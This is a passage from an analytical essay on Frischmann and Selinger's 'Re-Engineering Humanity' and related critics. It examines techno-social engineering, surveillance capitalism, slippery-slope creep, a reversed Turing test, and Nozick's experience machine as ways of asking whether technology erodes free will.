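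Shoshana Zuboff explains the business behind the technique Yeung describes. Frischmann and Selinger draw on her earlier work on "surveillance capitalism", an economic system that makes money by extracting data about people to predict and alter what they do. In that work, Zuboff left open whether the system would become dominant or prove a dead end. She is much more confident in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). She argues that companies that sell predictions have a reason to make them come true, and she calls the ability to shape behaviour through networked devices for other people's ends "instrumentarian power". She contrasts this with totalitarian power, which uses terror and demands belief, whereas instrumentarian power only requires people to act in certain ways, whatever they believe.

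One of Zuboff's examples is Pokémon Go, a phone game that sends players to real places to catch imaginary creatures. Businesses paid the game's maker to bring players to their doors, so the company was selling the players' visits while the players thought they were hunting creatures. The example clearly shows a commercial motive for control, but not that companies can produce any behaviour they like. Zuboff's broader claims are open to Doctorow's complaint that critics take technology companies' sales pitches at face value.

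Frischmann and Selinger agree with much of this, but they focus more on how repeated steering affects a person's habits and abilities. They also include steering that people choose for themselves, which does not fit well with an account of companies acting on the public.

### Are the tools neutral, and is all influence the same?

Frischmann and Selinger argue that tools make some actions easier than others, and do so differently for different people. They are replying to defenders of digital products, who often argue, as gun-rights campaigners do about guns, that a tool is neutral and only its uses are good or bad. Unlike Otto's notebook, an iPhone also gives other parties access to its owner and some control over what she sees.

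The objection that tools are neutral has a simpler reply when a company continues to run the service. A hammer's maker has no part in its use after selling it, but a company keeps running its feed and can change it between visits. While a reader uses the feed to follow the news, the company uses it to pursue its own targets. The distinction between a neutral tool and its use therefore cannot excuse the company, because the company is one of the users. The objection is still right that ranking software in general favours nobody. The same code could help readers reach goals they had set for themselves, so criticism should fall on the targets and on whoever chose them.

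Another worry is that the charge of control is empty because every environment shapes the people in it. Frischmann and Selinger address this by asking how an emotionally engineered Facebook would differ from a novel. They mention its scale, its presence throughout a person's surroundings, its close personalisation, and the attempt to make people's responses predictable by design. They concede that these factors are "complex, hard to mark and evaluate". Andy Clark, whose view of the extended mind they criticise, expects people's control over their lives to remain "precisely the kind we always had: no more, no less". Frischmann and Selinger call this wishful thinking, but neither they nor Clark offer a way to measure that control.

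Under this definition, the charge of control isn't empty, because it doesn't apply to novels, bridges or the weather. A novelist may want readers to cry on page 200, but she cannot see whether they do or rewrite the page for those who don't. If an e-book company tracked where each reader's attention flagged and rewrote the next chapter to keep her reading, it would be doing something that no printed novel does.

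Parents and teachers do exercise this kind of control. They have aims for children, watch them closely and adjust their surroundings all day long. The objection is right that nobody could abolish it or would want to. But societies still regulate it. They inspect schools, limit punishment and expect parents' authority to end when the child grows up. The fact that a practice is universal is therefore little help in deciding how much of it a particular company should be free to carry out.

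### What if nobody intended it?

Technology companies can often say truthfully that nobody set out to produce the behaviour their critics describe. Frischmann and Selinger, discussing online contracts, write that they "aren't making claims about the intentions of designers". Winner gives the example of a mechanical tomato harvester, developed by researchers at the University of California, which was so expensive that only large farms could use it. Within about ten years, the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 to 600. Winner does not suggest that the researchers plotted against small farmers. *Langdon Winner. 'Do Artifacts Have Politics?' (2023)*, a short commentary on Winner's essay, likewise stresses that technologies can create power relations without any obvious political intent.

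These examples show that technology can have political effects that nobody planned, but they do not establish control, because control requires a target. Someone can choose a target without understanding how it is reached. A farmer who saves seed from the tallest plants each year is breeding for height, even without knowing anything about genes. Likewise, a company that keeps whichever sign-up page performs best has chosen its target, even if it never learns that the page works by confusing people.

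Sometimes, though, there is no target. Each company that puts an "I agree" button on its website wants its own visitors to click. If people have learned from all those buttons to click without thinking on their televisions too, that is an effect of the whole system, which no company intended or monitors. It may be techno-social engineering, and harmful, but it is not control. Frischmann and Selinger's concept is therefore broader than the charge that people are under someone's control, and evidence for one does not automatically support the other.

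### Consent, exit and self-training

People can agree to be controlled. An athlete who hires a coach has chosen to follow the coach's training plan, and the coach still decides how far she runs on Tuesday. So the fact that users choose these services and can leave them, probably the most natural defence, doesn't rule out control. The defence does have some force, because a company whose customers can easily go elsewhere is less able to steer them. The companion apps that tried hardest to stop people saying goodbye also made some users want to quit.

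The choice is also less specific than the defence implies. Somebody who joined X in August 2026 agreed to use its feed, but by December the company had changed how much a like counted, and she had no say in it. Many people also can't realistically stay away. Frischmann and Selinger write that it is "hardly a 'choice' to plug in anymore", and note that employers expect more work from staff once a device gives staff time to do it. Someone who dislikes being reachable at all hours can switch off her phone, but she may then be less available than her colleagues.

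Frischmann and Selinger also think that a service can shape the consent it relies on. They argue that over about a decade, Facebook encouraged hundreds of millions of people to share more widely, which changed what they were willing to agree to. A user's decision to join might be fully her own, while what she agrees to later reflects years of using the product. This is plausible, but it is difficult to separate Facebook's effect from a general change in social norms.

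In *Freedom and control in the digital age* (2020), Erol draws on the philosopher Gilles Deleuze, who thought that modern societies were replacing confinement with a looser form of control, in which people move freely along paths laid out for them. Erol argues that people now want others to watch them, as their attention to likes and shares suggests, whereas in older theories of surveillance they fear being watched. Erol concludes that people's consent has become part of the system that controls them.

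Nothing could count against this version. Under it, a user who refuses is free, and a user's agreement is evidence of how deeply she is controlled. A better test compares what people choose inside an environment with what they choose when they have some distance from it. The smartphone users who set limits on their own future use allow this comparison. Their choices suggest that they wanted much, but not all, of their earlier use.

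The people in that example were using one piece of software to keep themselves from using another. Frischmann and Selinger acknowledge that people train themselves, so it may seem unfair to say that a company controls them.

Who set the target matters here too. A runner who tells her watch to buzz whenever she slows down has chosen the pace, so she is controlling herself with the watch's help. If the manufacturer also adjusts the reminders to make her open its app more often, it is pursuing a target that she didn't set. The two targets may coincide for months, but they conflict when she is injured and needs to rest. The app may then go quiet, or it may warn her that she is about to lose her streak. She is partly responsible because she put the watch on, but that doesn't reduce the manufacturer's responsibility for what the reminders do.

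### A default, a feed and a navigation app

The degree of control depends on how closely a company observes people, how quickly it adjusts its design, how well the adjustments work and how easily people can get out. Three familiar designs differ considerably on these factors.

| | Fixed default on a cookie banner | Personalised feed | Navigation app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | More visitors accept tracking | More replies, viewing or return visits | The driver's destination, and perhaps aims of the company's own |
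| Observation | At most, the overall acceptance rate | Each user's reactions | Each driver's position and speed |
| Adjustment | None, or an occasional redesign | Each time the user asks for more posts | Throughout the journey |
| Way out | Change the setting | Switch to another feed, or leave | Ignore the directions |

A default may involve no control. If a small shop copies a cookie banner from a template and never looks at it again, the banner influences visitors, perhaps strongly, but the shop isn't observing or adjusting anything. A large retailer that tests 20 banners and keeps the one with the highest acceptance rate is controlling its visitors' choices as a group. After the retailer stops testing, the banner keeps producing the result it was selected for. The two sites could have identical banners, so an investigator would have to know how each company arrived at its design to tell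 whether it was exercising control.

The personalised feed fits the definition much better, because it observes each person separately and adjusts to them almost continuously. That makes close control possible, but it doesn't guarantee strong effects. A plain default can change more people's choices in a single visit than a sophisticated feed changes political opinions in seven weeks. Critics of personalised technology sometimes infer that its effects are strong because its control is precise.

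A navigation app can give both the driver and the company control over where she goes. The driver enters a destination, and if she misses a turning, the app finds a new route there. To that extent, she is in charge. But if the company sends some drivers along side streets to collect data, as either Frischmann or Selinger came to suspect, it also controls where those drivers go. They could ignore the detour, but they would find it hard to tell that it was for the company's benefit, because it would look the same on the screen as one that avoids a traffic jam.

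A self-driving car could take away the option of ignoring directions. Frischmann and Selinger imagine a parent on the way to a child's championship football match when the car suddenly turns round, because the traffic system has given priority to people heading downtown on business. The system observes the same things as today's navigation apps, but it controls the car directly instead of advising the driver.

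Insurers have considered measures that fall between control and influence. In a passage that Frischmann and Selinger quote, Zuboff describes industry proposals to monitor drivers and respond to their behaviour in real time, with rewards such as discounts and coupons, and penalties such as higher premiums, curfews and locking the engine. A driver who doesn't care about a coupon can keep driving as before, but she can't do much about a locked engine, even if the insurer is using both to get her to slow down.

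## Why does it go unnoticed, and how can it be detected?

Most techno-social engineering is harder to notice than an insurer locking a driver's engine, because it spreads in small steps and the people who take each step usually have a sensible reason for it. Frischmann and Selinger call this "techno-social engineering creep", adapting the phrase from "function creep", in which a tool made for one purpose acquires others. The American driving licence, for instance, began as proof that its holder could drive and is now also used as identification for buying alcohol and boarding planes.

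### The activity watch

Their main example is the school district that gave pupils activity watches. Frischmann first told the story in 2016. His son, a first-grader, came home and announced that he had won a new watch. In a letter, the district explained that it had a $1.5 million grant for physical education and wanted to find out how active its pupils were. It was choosing groups of children at random to wear the watches day and night for nine days, and each family would then get a report on its child.

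Everyone involved had good reasons to go along. The district had an obesity problem and a shrinking budget, and the federal government was paying. Parents trusted the school, and a watch seemed less intrusive than a rule about exercise. The children were thrilled to have been picked. Refusing took effort, because the letter did not mention opting out and a parent who objected had to disappoint an excited child and explain the objection to the school.

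Frischmann asked friends in the town what they thought. None had seen a problem, and all had let their children take part. He kept his son out, after a long explanation to the boy. He also learned that the district had not put the scheme through the kind of ethics review that universities require for research on people. The word "surveillance" in his letter, which nobody had used before, caught the officials' attention most. The watches recorded the same things as the week before, but now people thought about a school monitoring children at bathtime and bedtime.

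Frischmann's main worry was that the children would accept more monitoring as adults, which better disclosure and consent could not address. Nobody had counted this as a harm, partly because it would appear years later and in other places. In an interview quoted in Stanford CIS's *Can Technology Turn Humans Into Machines?*, he said that people quickly notice immediate harms, but "when it has subtle effects we often don't stop to assess".

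Parents can also buy a sock that tracks a baby's heart rate and oxygen level, Oral Roberts University graded students partly on data from their Fitbits, and more than 70 large American companies started similar programmes for their staff. Each organisation made its own decision, so nobody had to decide whether a person should be monitored for life.

### How the steps add up

Frischmann and Selinger picture society moving down a "slippery-sloped path". Gravity stands for the pull of efficiency, productivity and easy happiness, which makes each new convenience look worth having. Friction stands for whatever slows the movement, such as public argument, competing values and institutions that can refuse. The path becomes slippery when something wears this friction away. In their metaphor, "down" is only a direction and doesn't imply that the destination is good or bad.

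Engineered complacency, as Frischmann and Selinger call it, is one thing that wears friction away. People who have learned from their surroundings not to question new technology are less likely to notice when it threatens something they value. To show how this might work, Frischmann and Selinger imagine a school board meeting a few years after the watches arrived. The board proposes adding a sensor that monitors brain activity, so that teachers can see who is paying attention. It will start with older pupils who already wear the watches and reach everyone within two years. Later, software will use the readings to tailor each child's lessons. Most parents would presumably have refused a brain sensor if the district had offered it first, but it might seem modest as an upgrade to a familiar watch.

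Steps can also add up when people are paying attention. Frischmann and Selinger call this "humanity's techno-social dilemma" and model it on the tragedy of the commons, which the ecologist Garrett Hardin made famous. Suppose ten herders share a pasture. An extra sheep earns its owner £10 but does £15 of damage to the grass, which costs each herder £1.50. The owner gains £8.50 overall, so adding the sheep is rational. If all ten add a sheep, each earns £10, loses £15 and ends up £5 worse off.

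The watches follow a similar pattern. A family that takes part gets a fitness report and a happy child, but it also makes monitoring children seem slightly more normal, which mostly harms other families. Refusing would mean giving up the benefits while hardly changing what the town regards as normal. Each family's choice can therefore be reasonable even if most parents would dislike the combined result.

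But Frischmann and Selinger say the comparison fails in one respect. Hardin's herders bring the disaster on themselves, whereas "we both herd ourselves and get herded by others". People often can't tell whether a company has imposed a technology on them, whether they have been short-sighted, or both.

Surveillance may also be harder to limit than overgrazing because it may change how much privacy people want. Adding a sheep does not change what a herder wants from the pasture, so all ten herders can see the grass thinning and agree on a limit. If people come to want less privacy, they could lose all of it and see nothing wrong.

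### Does one step really lead to the next?

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein consider the slippery slope argument the weakest objection to nudges. Thaler mocks it as "nudgephobia", a fear of being nudged down a slope while standing on flat ground. He points out that people can make the same argument against anything, including free speech, and says they should judge each proposal on its merits.

Frischmann and Selinger agree that many slippery-slope arguments are bad. Their example is the claim that banning assault rifles will lead to a ban on all guns, then to the loss of other constitutional rights and finally to the end of democracy, with no account of how any of this would happen. To make a good argument, they say, a person has to name a plausible mechanism linking one step to the next and explain why it deserves to be taken seriously.

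The number of steps also matters. Suppose it takes five steps to get from activity watches to lessons based on brain scans, and each has a 70 per cent chance of following the one before. The chance of completing all five is about 17 per cent (0.7⁵). If the first step still had a 70 per cent chance, but each step made the next five percentage points more likely, the chance would be about 32 per cent. Creep means that earlier steps increase the chance of later ones, so evidence for it has to show that taking one step makes people more willing to take another.

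This also narrows the disagreement with Thaler, because effects on later decisions are part of a proposal's merits. Suppose a watch programme is worth $100,000 to a town but raises the chance of a later programme that would do $2 million of harm. The watches are still worth having if they raise that chance by three percentage points, a hidden cost of $60,000, but not if they raise it by six, which costs $120,000. Nobody has measured the size of this effect for any such programme.

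*Re-Engineering Humanity* gives satellite navigation as an example of a linked series. Frischmann and Selinger think people would have been much less willing to accept apps that share their location with friends if they had not already got used to navigation in their cars. Doorbell cameras followed a similar course. The law professor Woodrow Hartzog, quoted in AIGG's *Creeping in*, says the cameras first showed only the area in front of the door and now come with facial recognition and a range of 1.5 miles. But we would expect to see the same sequences if people simply liked each new feature for its own sake.

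*Privacy Nicks* (2024), which Selinger wrote with Hartzog and Johanna Gunawan, describes a more specific mechanism. A "nick" is a use of technology that exposes more information about people but carries little risk of immediate harm, such as a camera in a pair of glasses. A "chop" carries a serious and immediate risk, as when a stalker identifies someone with a facial recognition app. American law sometimes addresses chops but almost never nicks, so nicks multiply and people get used to them. Courts and legislators judge what violates privacy partly by what people expect, so as expectations fall, the law permits more and larger intrusions can pass as nicks.

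Hartzog applies this reasoning to facial recognition in *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity*. The article argues that even harmless uses, such as unlocking a phone, can make people more willing to accept dangerous ones, and that a ban is the only adequate response.

The legal half of the mechanism is fairly well supported, since American courts ask what privacy people can reasonably expect, but the psychological half needs more evidence. *Privacy Nicks* gives the example of security cameras, which people once thought wildly invasive and now barely notice. Familiarity may explain the change, but people may also have decided the cameras were useful.

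The school district could have run a better test because it chose pupils at random. It could have asked pupils who had worn the watches and pupils who had not how they felt about other kinds of monitoring. Greater acceptance among the wearers would have supported Frischmann, while equal or lower acceptance after nine days with a watch would have counted against him.

Refusals and reversals also count against a steady slide. San Francisco banned its city agencies from using facial recognition in 2019, although Creative Good's *Facial recognition is already here* notes that the ban exempted companies. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argues that courts restore the balance when new tools give the police more power. In 2018, for example, the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get long-term records of a phone's location. *Privacy Nicks* replies that surveillance has kept growing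 however strong the law becomes, and concludes, "We are on track to tolerate everything." That goes too far, since the same article acknowledges public resistance to number-plate cameras. It predicts that the cameras will spread anyway, but some American cities, including Austin, have since dropped them.

In *Humanity's Halting Problem*, a review of the book, Riggio (2018) objects to the image of a slippery slope, which he calls a textbook fallacy that treats distinct actions as one. More importantly, he thinks the image hides who is acting and who benefits, because a person who slips is at the mercy of the ground. He prefers "path of least resistance", an idea he takes from the theorist Paul Virilio. People naturally look for the least stressful way to do everyday tasks. Technology companies build easier ways to do these tasks, spread them through partnerships with schools and governments,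 and profit from the results.

Frischmann and Selinger can answer the charge of fallacy, since they ask for a mechanism at each step and leave room for resistance. Riggio's complaint about responsibility is stronger. Gravity is a poor image for decisions that particular companies make for profit, because it acts on everything and nobody is responsible for it. Frischmann and Selinger do name such companies elsewhere in the book, arguing, for example, that Google offers schools cheap technology partly to win lifelong customers. But Riggio's own account, in which a greedy elite manipulates everyone else, doesn't fit the activity watches very well. The officials who promoted them were trying to make children healthier, and they too were taking the path of least resistance.

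### Turing's test turned round

If each step looks reasonable, people need a way to notice how those steps have changed them. Frischmann and Selinger propose a techno-social engineering test, which builds on Frischmann's earlier reversal of the Turing test. In Turing's 1950 version, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. A machine that the judge mistakes for a person may deserve to be called intelligent.

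Judges at an annual competition based on Turing's test sometimes mistook humans for computers. Three of them took Cynthia Clay, an expert on Shakespeare, for a computer, one because they believed no human would know so much about the plays. Clay had obviously not stopped thinking, so the mistake mainly reflected what the judges expected of a human.

Frischmann and Selinger therefore compare people instead with a simple machine that follows fixed instructions and doesn't try to deceive anyone. The people behave naturally, and the observer can be a computer program. A person "passes" if the observer cannot distinguish her from the machine, so a pass is a warning sign.

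The test has two steps:

1. **Observation.** Run a real experiment or a thought experiment to find out whether people in a particular setting behave like simple machines, so that a machine could take their place without any significant loss. If they do, a yellow light comes on.
2. **Evaluation.** Ask whether the setting is harming the people in it. If it is, the light turns red, and the next task is to find out how deep the problem goes and look for alternatives. If not, it turns green.

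The computer scientists Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford criticised Turing's original test because, even if a machine passed, people would still argue about what that meant. Frischmann and Selinger consider that debate the most useful part of the test and make it their second step.

### The four versions

They describe four versions of the test, each of which looks at a different ability.

| Version | What the observer asks for | What usually gives people away |
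|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Sums of increasing difficulty | They get tired and make mistakes |
| Random numbers | A number every five seconds for ten minutes | They follow habits, such as avoiding repeats |
| Rationality | Choices between gambles and similar problems | They choose inconsistently and respond to context |
| Common sense | Answers to everyday problems | They draw on knowledge that people share |

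In the random-number version, each participant produces 120 numbers. If they are single digits chosen at random, about 12 should match the digit just before them. Many people avoid these consecutive repeats because they don't feel random. A random list would have none only about once in 280,000 attempts, so a list without any almost certainly came from a person. A computer generates its numbers by applying a formula to a "seed" number, and an observer who knows both can predict every number it will produce.

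In the rationality version, the machine always makes the choice that best serves a fixed set of goals. Problems devised by the economist Maurice Allais show how people differ from such a machine. In one, people choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many take the certain million. In another, they choose between an 11 per cent chance of $1 million and a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, and many take the $5 million gamble.

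No fixed set of values can justify both choices. Let *u*(1) and *u*(5) be the values a person places on winning $1 million and $5 million, with winning nothing valued at zero. Preferring the certain million means that *u*(1) is greater than 0.89*u*(1) + 0.10*u*(5), so 0.11*u*(1) is greater than 0.10*u*(5). Preferring the $5 million gamble in the second problem means the opposite. The simple machine's choices are never inconsistent in this way, but a person may reasonably care about how it would feel to throw away a guaranteed fortune.

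To examine common sense, Frischmann and Selinger imagine Alice, who falls asleep in a taxi and wakes to find that the driver has left her in the wrong place. She could read street signs, judge whether the area feels safe and ask someone for directions. When one of them asked people online what common sense suggested, many said she should order an Uber. Several replies came in before anyone expressed surprise that nobody had suggested asking for help.

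Using a phone is a sensible answer. The concern is that people acquire common sense by facing the same problems and telling each other what worked. If technology solves a problem, they may stop learning how to deal with it, and if it solved every everyday problem, they would lose that kind of common sense altogether. A complete loss is doubtful because new tools also create new problems. One reader of the manuscript pointed out that with her navigation system she drove to places she would never have dared to go, where she had to learn other things. A student suggested that common sense matters most as a backup, so the best time to test Alice would be when her phone's battery is dead.

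Frischmann and Selinger think only the last two versions bear on what it means to be human. A woman who calculates as fast as a computer has a rare talent, but neither she nor her slower friends are less human for it. Much the same is true of someone who can generate numbers like a machine, so neither result is cause for concern. Rationality and common sense are different because they involve how people decide what matters to them and how they understand one another. Someone who stopped reconsidering her goals, or no longer shared ordinary knowledge with her neighbours, would have lost abilities she needs to run her life and live with other people.

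They also distinguish behaving like a machine in a particular place from becoming like one. The psychologist Keith Stanovich notes that the model of rational choice best fits people and firms under harsh constraints, such as subsistence farmers or companies in fierce competition. A government could similarly design an office in which nudges made every worker perfectly rational. The effect would be confined to the office unless the workers still chose like machines at home. In that case the office would have changed them, although that might not always be bad for them.

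### Clicking "I agree"

To apply the observational step to online contracts, a researcher could compare 1,000 people with 1,000 copies of a program that clicks "I agree" on every page. The observer would see whether each participant opened the terms and whether they accepted them. Some contracts would contain a clause that no sensible person would accept. People would pass if their records matched the program's even on those contracts.

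An experiment by Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch suggests that most people accept online terms without noticing what they contain. They asked 543 students to sign up for an invented social network whose terms required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. The terms were accepted by 93 per cent of the students, and 98 per cent missed the clause. Suppose an observer had to tell these students from an equal number of programs that always accept, knowing only who had accepted. The observer could identify the 7 per cent who refused as human but would have to guess about the rest, and so would be right about 53.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing alone. By this measure the students were hard to distinguish from programs, although students in a study had little reason to fear that the clause would be enforced.

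Passing the test doesn't by itself show that anyone has lost the ability to think, since clicking without reading is a rational response to terms that users cannot change. The legal philosopher Danaher (2016) stresses in *Reverse Turing Tests* that the set-up of a test can make people look mechanical. The page does this by offering only one useful button, which gives users hardly any way to show judgement.

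The evaluation therefore has to include behaviour beyond the page where people click. Frischmann and Selinger ask whether the habit of clicking to agree carries over into other parts of people's lives, but they leave the question open. A researcher could test this by giving the same people a contract with terms they could change and seeing whether they still clicked at once. The cookie-banner experiments suggest that many would not, since people were somewhat more willing to accept tracking from companies they knew. If they did still click at once, that would be a warning sign that the habit had spread. Even if they didn't, someone might object to the rights people sign away in these contracts, but that objection would be to the terms, not to the effect of clicking on the mind.

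### An evening on a video feed

The book's test also works for video feeds, though the book does not apply it to them. The simple machine could be a program that plays a video if it resembles those the viewer has watched before, otherwise swipes to the next one, and stops only when the phone runs out of power. The observer would compare the program's record with a real viewer's to see what each played, for how long, and when each stopped.

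A researcher could normally tell a person from the program because she responds to reasons that don't affect the program. She might stop watching because she has to get up early, or sit through a dull video because her cousin made it. The researcher could test this by scheduling early appointments on the mornings after half of the evenings. If she watched for just as long before an appointment as on other evenings, and her choices of video also resembled the program's, she would be likely to pass the test, meaning that the researcher couldn't tell her from the program.

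It would take many evenings to be sure. Suppose the observer sees 20 pairs of records and has to say which in each pair is the viewer's. Guessing would produce 15 or more correct answers only about 2 per cent of the time, so a score that high would show that she differs from the program. A lower score would not show that she is the same, because an observer who could identify her 70 per cent of the time would still get fewer than 15 right in more than half of such trials. A convincing pass would need hundreds of pairs, probably from many viewers.

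Testing whether a feed controls its viewers would require asking them what they wanted. A nurse who has finished a long shift may plan to watch two hours of undemanding videos, do so and feel better. Another viewer may intend to stop at ten, carry on until midnight and regret it in the morning. Their viewing records could be identical, but the test should flag only the second viewer, particularly if this happens to her most nights. A researcher could also add a pause to the feed at ten. If the second viewer then put her phone down, it would show that she can still stop and that the feed's design normally keeps her from doing so.

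This example also shows a weakness in the rationality version. Someone who keeps swiping when she wants to sleep behaves mechanically but not rationally, so a test for perfect rationality alone would miss her.

### What counts as machine-like?

Many useful habits look mechanical. A simple machine could easily replace a driver at the task of braking at every red traffic light, and everyone is safer because she doesn't deliberate. Frischmann and Selinger recognise that being able to act without thinking may be valuable. But if useful habits also trigger the yellow light, it will come on constantly, and the result will depend almost entirely on the evaluation that follows. They give much less guidance on evaluation than on observation, and two people who agreed on every observation could still disagree about whether a habit deserves a red light.

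The standard of comparison is also open to dispute. Danaher remarks that ideas about machines partly reflect culture. Arnold Schwarzenegger, for example, argued that the robot he played in *The Terminator* would say "I will be back", without the contraction, because it was a machine. The AI researcher Bryson (2016), replying to Danaher, rejects the idea that people become more like machines when they reason better. Neither people nor computers have time to work out the best answer to every problem, so both rely on shortcuts. She sees common sense as a collection of these shortcuts that people have built into their cultures. She expected machines to acquire more and more common sense, and people to become more rational as they learned more.

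Bryson was right about the machines. Frischmann and Selinger wrote in 2018 that computers had not yet met Turing's prediction for conversation. But in a 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges chatted for five minutes with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was told to play a human character, and picked the model as the human 73 per cent of the time. A current chatbot could also easily tell Alice to look for a street sign or ask a passer-by.

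"Like a machine" therefore can't mean "like a computer" any more. If it did, a thoughtful letter-writer would count as machine-like because a chatbot can write a similar letter. The comparison still makes sense if "machine" means what Frischmann and Selinger specify, something that follows a fixed rule whatever the circumstances. The observer can then ask a clearer question, whether people in this setting still change what they do when they have a good reason to.

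### Has anyone run the tests?

Frischmann and Selinger acknowledged in their book that they had not formally run the "I agree" experiment, and nobody appears to have published a full run of any of the four versions since. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch came close to the observational step, but they studied whether people read contracts and did not compare people with machines.

*Toward the search for the perfect blade runner* (Epstein, 2022) reports a different test of "humanness", based on abilities that distinguished people from bots at the time. Many participants did surprisingly badly, even on simple questions about relationships or anatomy. People who placed themselves in marginal social categories, such as "other" for gender, scored lower and also rated themselves as less human, which is a good reason to use such tests to judge environments rather than to rank people.

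Frischmann once carried out something like the observational step by accident. He recounts in *Reversing Turing* that he was tired of Facebook's notifications about birthday greetings, so he changed the date on his profile to a random day in summer. Greetings arrived on that day too. Most were from people who didn't know his birthday, but two were from close relatives who did. The relatives had responded to the prompt much as a simple program would, though he doesn't say how many others saw the wrong date and ignored it.

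## What do people lose by it, if anything?

Frischmann's two relatives came to no harm by wishing him a happy birthday on the wrong day. People who respond to prompts without thinking may be content, so anyone who believes these people have lost something has to explain what they have lost other than happiness. Frischmann and Selinger look for an answer in a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick.

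### Nozick's experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. Someone who plugged in might feel that she was writing a great novel, and would never suspect that she was floating in a tank. Nozick thought it would be a mistake to plug in. He was arguing against hedonism, the view that a life goes well only to the extent that it feels good. If hedonism were true, nobody would have a reason to refuse a lifetime of bliss, so if people do have a good reason, something besides how their lives feel must matter to them. Nozick suggested that we want to do things, and not just to have the experience of doing them.

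In *Why a Commitment to Pluralism Should Limit How Humanity Is Re-Engineered* (2020), a chapter adapted from their book, Frischmann and Selinger propose a further reason, which is that people value free will and plugging in hands the rest of one's life over to the machine's engineers. To separate free will from happiness, they change the offer so that Jane's life on the machine will feel exactly like the life she would have had anyway. A hedonist should think the two lives equally good and be willing to toss a coin, but they suspect that most people would refuse.

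Frischmann and Selinger then reverse the offer. Jane learns she has been on the machine all along and may leave for an identical life outside. They expect most people to stay, which looks awkward for them, since people who value free will should want to leave. Status quo bias, the tendency to prefer what one already has, would explain both reactions more simply. They reply that people who stay are betting on the free will they already believe they have, but admit that such people are doubting part of the story. Surveys don't settle the matter. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students whether they would leave a machine they had always lived in. When he told them nothing about the life outside, they split almost evenly.

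Some people have no objection to the machine. Frischmann asked a colleague how he would feel as a brain in a vat, with a technical system keeping him as happy as possible. "Extremely happy, I guess," the colleague answered, and he later said that he would choose it.

### Taking away the plug

In their 2016 essay *Utopia?* and again in their book, Frischmann and Selinger describe Experience Machine n.0, a version of the machine that nobody plugs in to. It consists of connected sensors and software in homes, cars, workplaces and eventually bodies, and it keeps everyone as happy as possible at the lowest cost to society. Companies and governments build it over decades, in small steps that each look reasonable. Frischmann and Selinger use it as a metaphor for where several technologies are heading together, and do not predict that anyone will finish it.

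Nozick asked whether a person would plug into a machine that simulated a life of her choosing. She could answer by consulting her own tastes, and people who chose differently could still live in the world outside. If the whole world is engineered, with no machine to plug into, the question becomes whether anyone may build such a world for everybody, including people not yet born. A hedonist who would happily plug herself in might still hesitate to make that choice for her neighbours.

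Nozick also took people's refusal to enter the machine as evidence that they cared about more than pleasure. In the new version, that evidence would gradually disappear. People who grew up inside the machine would have nothing to compare it with, and it would have shaped their tastes to suit what it supplied. They would presumably approve of it, but their approval would show only that the machine worked. In *Utopia?*, Frischmann and Selinger argue that people should therefore face the question now, while some might still object.

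The cheapest way to satisfy people may be to lower their expectations. Suppose satisfaction is the gap between what a person gets and what she expects, each on a scale from 0 to 10. If she gets 6 and expects 6, a system could add two points to her satisfaction by raising what she gets to 8, for £1,000, or by lowering her expectations to 4, for £10. A system designed to raise satisfaction at the lowest cost will lower her expectations, which is an induced preference shift. Frischmann and Selinger call the result "cheap bliss". They cite the economist Amartya Sen, who made the related point that a very poor person may be content because she has got used to having little, but her contentment is no reason to leave her daughters poor.

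In a review that Cambridge University Press quotes, the historian Lara Freidenfelds complains that technology companies promise to free people's time, then channel it into Facebook instead of art or education.

Frischmann and Selinger concede that the machine might even give people a taste for philosophy if that produced more pleasure overall. They would still object, because the machine would have determined what people came to enjoy.

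Frischmann and Selinger put the case to Peter Singer, a philosopher known for his work on animal suffering. He answered that he was enough of a hedonist to regard democracy as a means to an end, and that he would value the machine more if it really could give all sentient beings the greatest possible happiness for ever. Frischmann and Selinger take this seriously because there is so much misery in the world. They admit that choosing between the machine and the world as it is might be very difficult, but say that people can build something better than either.

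That is a sensible answer for policy, but it does not address the choice Singer was considering. His defence would not cover today's platforms anyway. Their software is mostly designed to increase clicks, replies and viewing time, so users may give up some freedom without getting the bliss.

### The two freedoms

Frischmann and Selinger think people in such a world would lose two related freedoms. The first, the freedom to be off, is freedom from programming, conditioning and control engineered by others. The second, freedom from engineered determinism, means freedom of will and practical agency. People lack this freedom when the design of their surroundings largely determines what they believe, want and do.

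A person can be free to be off without being free from engineered determinism, and vice versa. An employee whose boss expects replies at midnight is not free to be off, though she may still clearly recognise that she resents it. A man who can delete an app whenever he likes is free to be off, but if years of using it have left him unable to imagine wanting anything else, he has lost some of his freedom from engineered determinism.

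Both freedoms have a negative and a positive side, a distinction associated with the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Negative liberty is the absence of obstacles, and positive liberty is the ability to take charge of one's own life. No physical obstacle stops the employee from switching off her phone, but she also needs a job that she won't lose for doing so.

Frischmann and Selinger define free will as a person's "situated capability" to reflect on and determine her beliefs, preferences, values and intentions. This definition mostly avoids the long philosophical dispute over whether free will exists, given that every decision may have causes from before the person was born. "Situated" implies that the capability depends on circumstances, much as the ability to concentrate depends on how noisy the room is. A person can therefore have more free will in some places than in others, and designers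 can weaken it without directly changing her brain, for example by removing the pauses in which she would have reconsidered.

They offer a wager to anyone who doubts that free will exists: we should live, and organise society, as if it exists and matters. This resembles Pascal's argument for believing in God. Let *p* be the chance that free will exists, *L* the value of what people would lose if someone engineered it away, and *C* the value of what they would give up to protect it. Free will is worth protecting when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. If people would give up only some convenience, even a modest chance that free will exists is enough. But if they had to forgo a machine that could end all suffering, *C* would be enormous, and the wager might support Singer's view.

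Frischmann and Selinger's definition also makes their wager less important than it seems. People plainly can reconsider what they believe and want, at least to some degree, even if earlier causes determined that they would. A smart home or a feed could strengthen or weaken that ability whether or not determinism is true. Frischmann and Selinger need the wager mainly to claim that people are morally responsible for how they use the ability.

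### The argument from pluralism

Their case for protecting these freedoms rests on pluralism, the view that there is more than one justifiable way to live. The argument has four steps.

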